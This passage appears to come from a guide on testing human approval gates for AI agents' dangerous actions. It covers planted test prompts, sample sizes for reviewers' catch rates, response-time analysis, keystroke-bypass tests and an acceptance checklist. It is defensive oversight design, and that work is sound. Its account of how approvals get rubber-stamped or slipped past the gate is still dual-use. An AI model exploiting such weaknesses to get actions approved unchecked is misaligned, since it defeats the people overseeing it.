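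The gate also needs to show reviewers when an action they refused was real. Otherwise they may assume that every alarming request is a test and fail to report an actual attack. Buser and colleagues mention a related danger at airports, where screeners may think a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted image.

The tests also need to measure false refusals. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe tests on checked baggage in which half of the planted images were harmless bags, which let them measure false alarms. In their separate study of cabin baggage, screeners' alarm rate without a planted image ranged from 0% to 19%. A gate's tests should include harmless look-alikes, such as a deletion of the same size on the test server.

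### How many planted prompts, and how often

The number of planted prompts needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a true catch rate p and a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, it is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

At a true catch rate of 14%, close to that of Anthropic's testers, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 47 planted prompts:

1.96² × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.10² ≈ 47

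A margin of 5 points takes about 185 prompts, and halving the margin takes four times as many. If the catch rate is closer to 50%, a margin of 10 points takes about 97 prompts and a margin of 5 points takes about 385, so a designer who has no idea of the rate should plan for those numbers.

The formula is only approximate in small samples. If people catch 7 of 47, the plausible range is about 7% to 28%, which isn't centred on the observed 15%. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. Ten people who answer 19 prompts each give less information than 190 people who answer one each, because a careless person tends to be careless on every prompt.

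Comparing two versions of a prompt takes more tests. A designer needs about 100 planted prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 14% to 30%.

Airports usually plant images in 1% to 4% of bags. If one prompt in 50 is planted, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see two tests a day and reach 47 tests in about five weeks. A developer who answers three prompts a day would need about three years. Once the designer has removed most prompts, testing the team as a whole makes more sense. If each of ten people gets one planted prompt a week, the team reaches 47 tests in five weeks and 185 in about 19.

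These numbers are too small to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough comparison between screeners took about 100 planted images per screener, and more when most scores were high. A decision that affects someone's job needs several hundred.

### What response times can show

At 240 words a minute, a 40-word prompt takes 10 seconds to read, so someone who approves it after 0.6 seconds can't have read it. The approval may still be right, because they may have recognised the command or already read the agent's plan, but it doesn't show that anyone checked this request.

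A slow approval proves little, because the person may have spent the time answering a phone call or making coffee.

Timing should start when the whole prompt is visible in the active window. If a gate rejects approvals for the first 1,000 ms, an approval at 600 ms means the timing is faulty or something has bypassed the delay. A cluster of approvals just after 1,000 ms suggests that people are pressing the key as soon as the gate accepts approvals.

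Response times are more informative when compared across many prompts. A person who reads every word should take about 15 seconds longer over an 80-word prompt than over a 20-word one, and a person who skims will show a smaller difference. If long and short prompts take the same time, people are probably ignoring the text. The designer can also compare response times with results on planted prompts to see whether the quick approvals are the ones that let dangers through.

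### Testing early, held and repeated input

A program can test the gate's handling of keystrokes far more often than a person could. For the seven-state gate described earlier, it should run these tests against harmless actions:

- Early input: press and release Enter at a random moment, from half a second before the prompt appears until just before the gate is ready.
- Held input: press Enter before the prompt appears, hold it for five seconds and let go.
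- Repeated input: press Enter every 100 to 900 ms for 30 seconds, starting before the prompt appears.
- Double input: press Enter twice in quick succession once the gate is ready, with another prompt opening immediately afterwards.
- Valid input: wait until the gate is ready, then press Enter once.

The first three tests should produce no approvals. The fourth should approve the first prompt but not the second, and the fifth should always produce an approval. The fifth test is needed because a gate that rejected everything would pass the first three. The program should randomize the timings, because faults often appear only when two events are a few milliseconds apart.

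If a test runs n times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 runs, that is 0.3%. This limit applies only to the kinds of input and the computers tested, so the designer should repeat the test on each operating system and terminal that people use, and after every change to the gate.

### An acceptance checklist

No study establishes what score an approval gate should reach, so the thresholds below are judgements. The catch-rate threshold is low. If people refuse 106 of 185 planted prompts, their true catch rate is probably at least 50%. Anthropic's testers would have failed by a wide margin, while people using the best interface in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues would have passed. An owner whose database would be very hard to replace should demand a higher catch rate.

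If a gate's catch rate is too low, the company shouldn't count on its reviewers to stop dangerous actions. It can improve the prompt and test again, but until the gate passes, it should take the dangerous permissions away from the agent or put them behind a hard stop.

| What to test | Pass if |
|---|---|
| Early, held, repeated and double input | Each test runs 1,000 times without a wrong approval, and the gate accepts all 1,000 valid presses |
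| Changes after approval | The gate voids the approval every time the action, the target or a recorded fact changes, and every time the approval expires |
| Messages from other software | None counts as an approval |
| Safety of planted prompts | None runs a command, and every real action that had to wait gets a new prompt |
| Catch rate | People refuse at least 106 of 185 planted dangers |
| False refusals | People refuse at most 10 of 100 harmless look-alikes |
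| Response times | Longer prompts take longer to approve, and approvals don't cluster at the moment the gate opens |
| Bypassing | At least nine in ten sessions run with the gate on |
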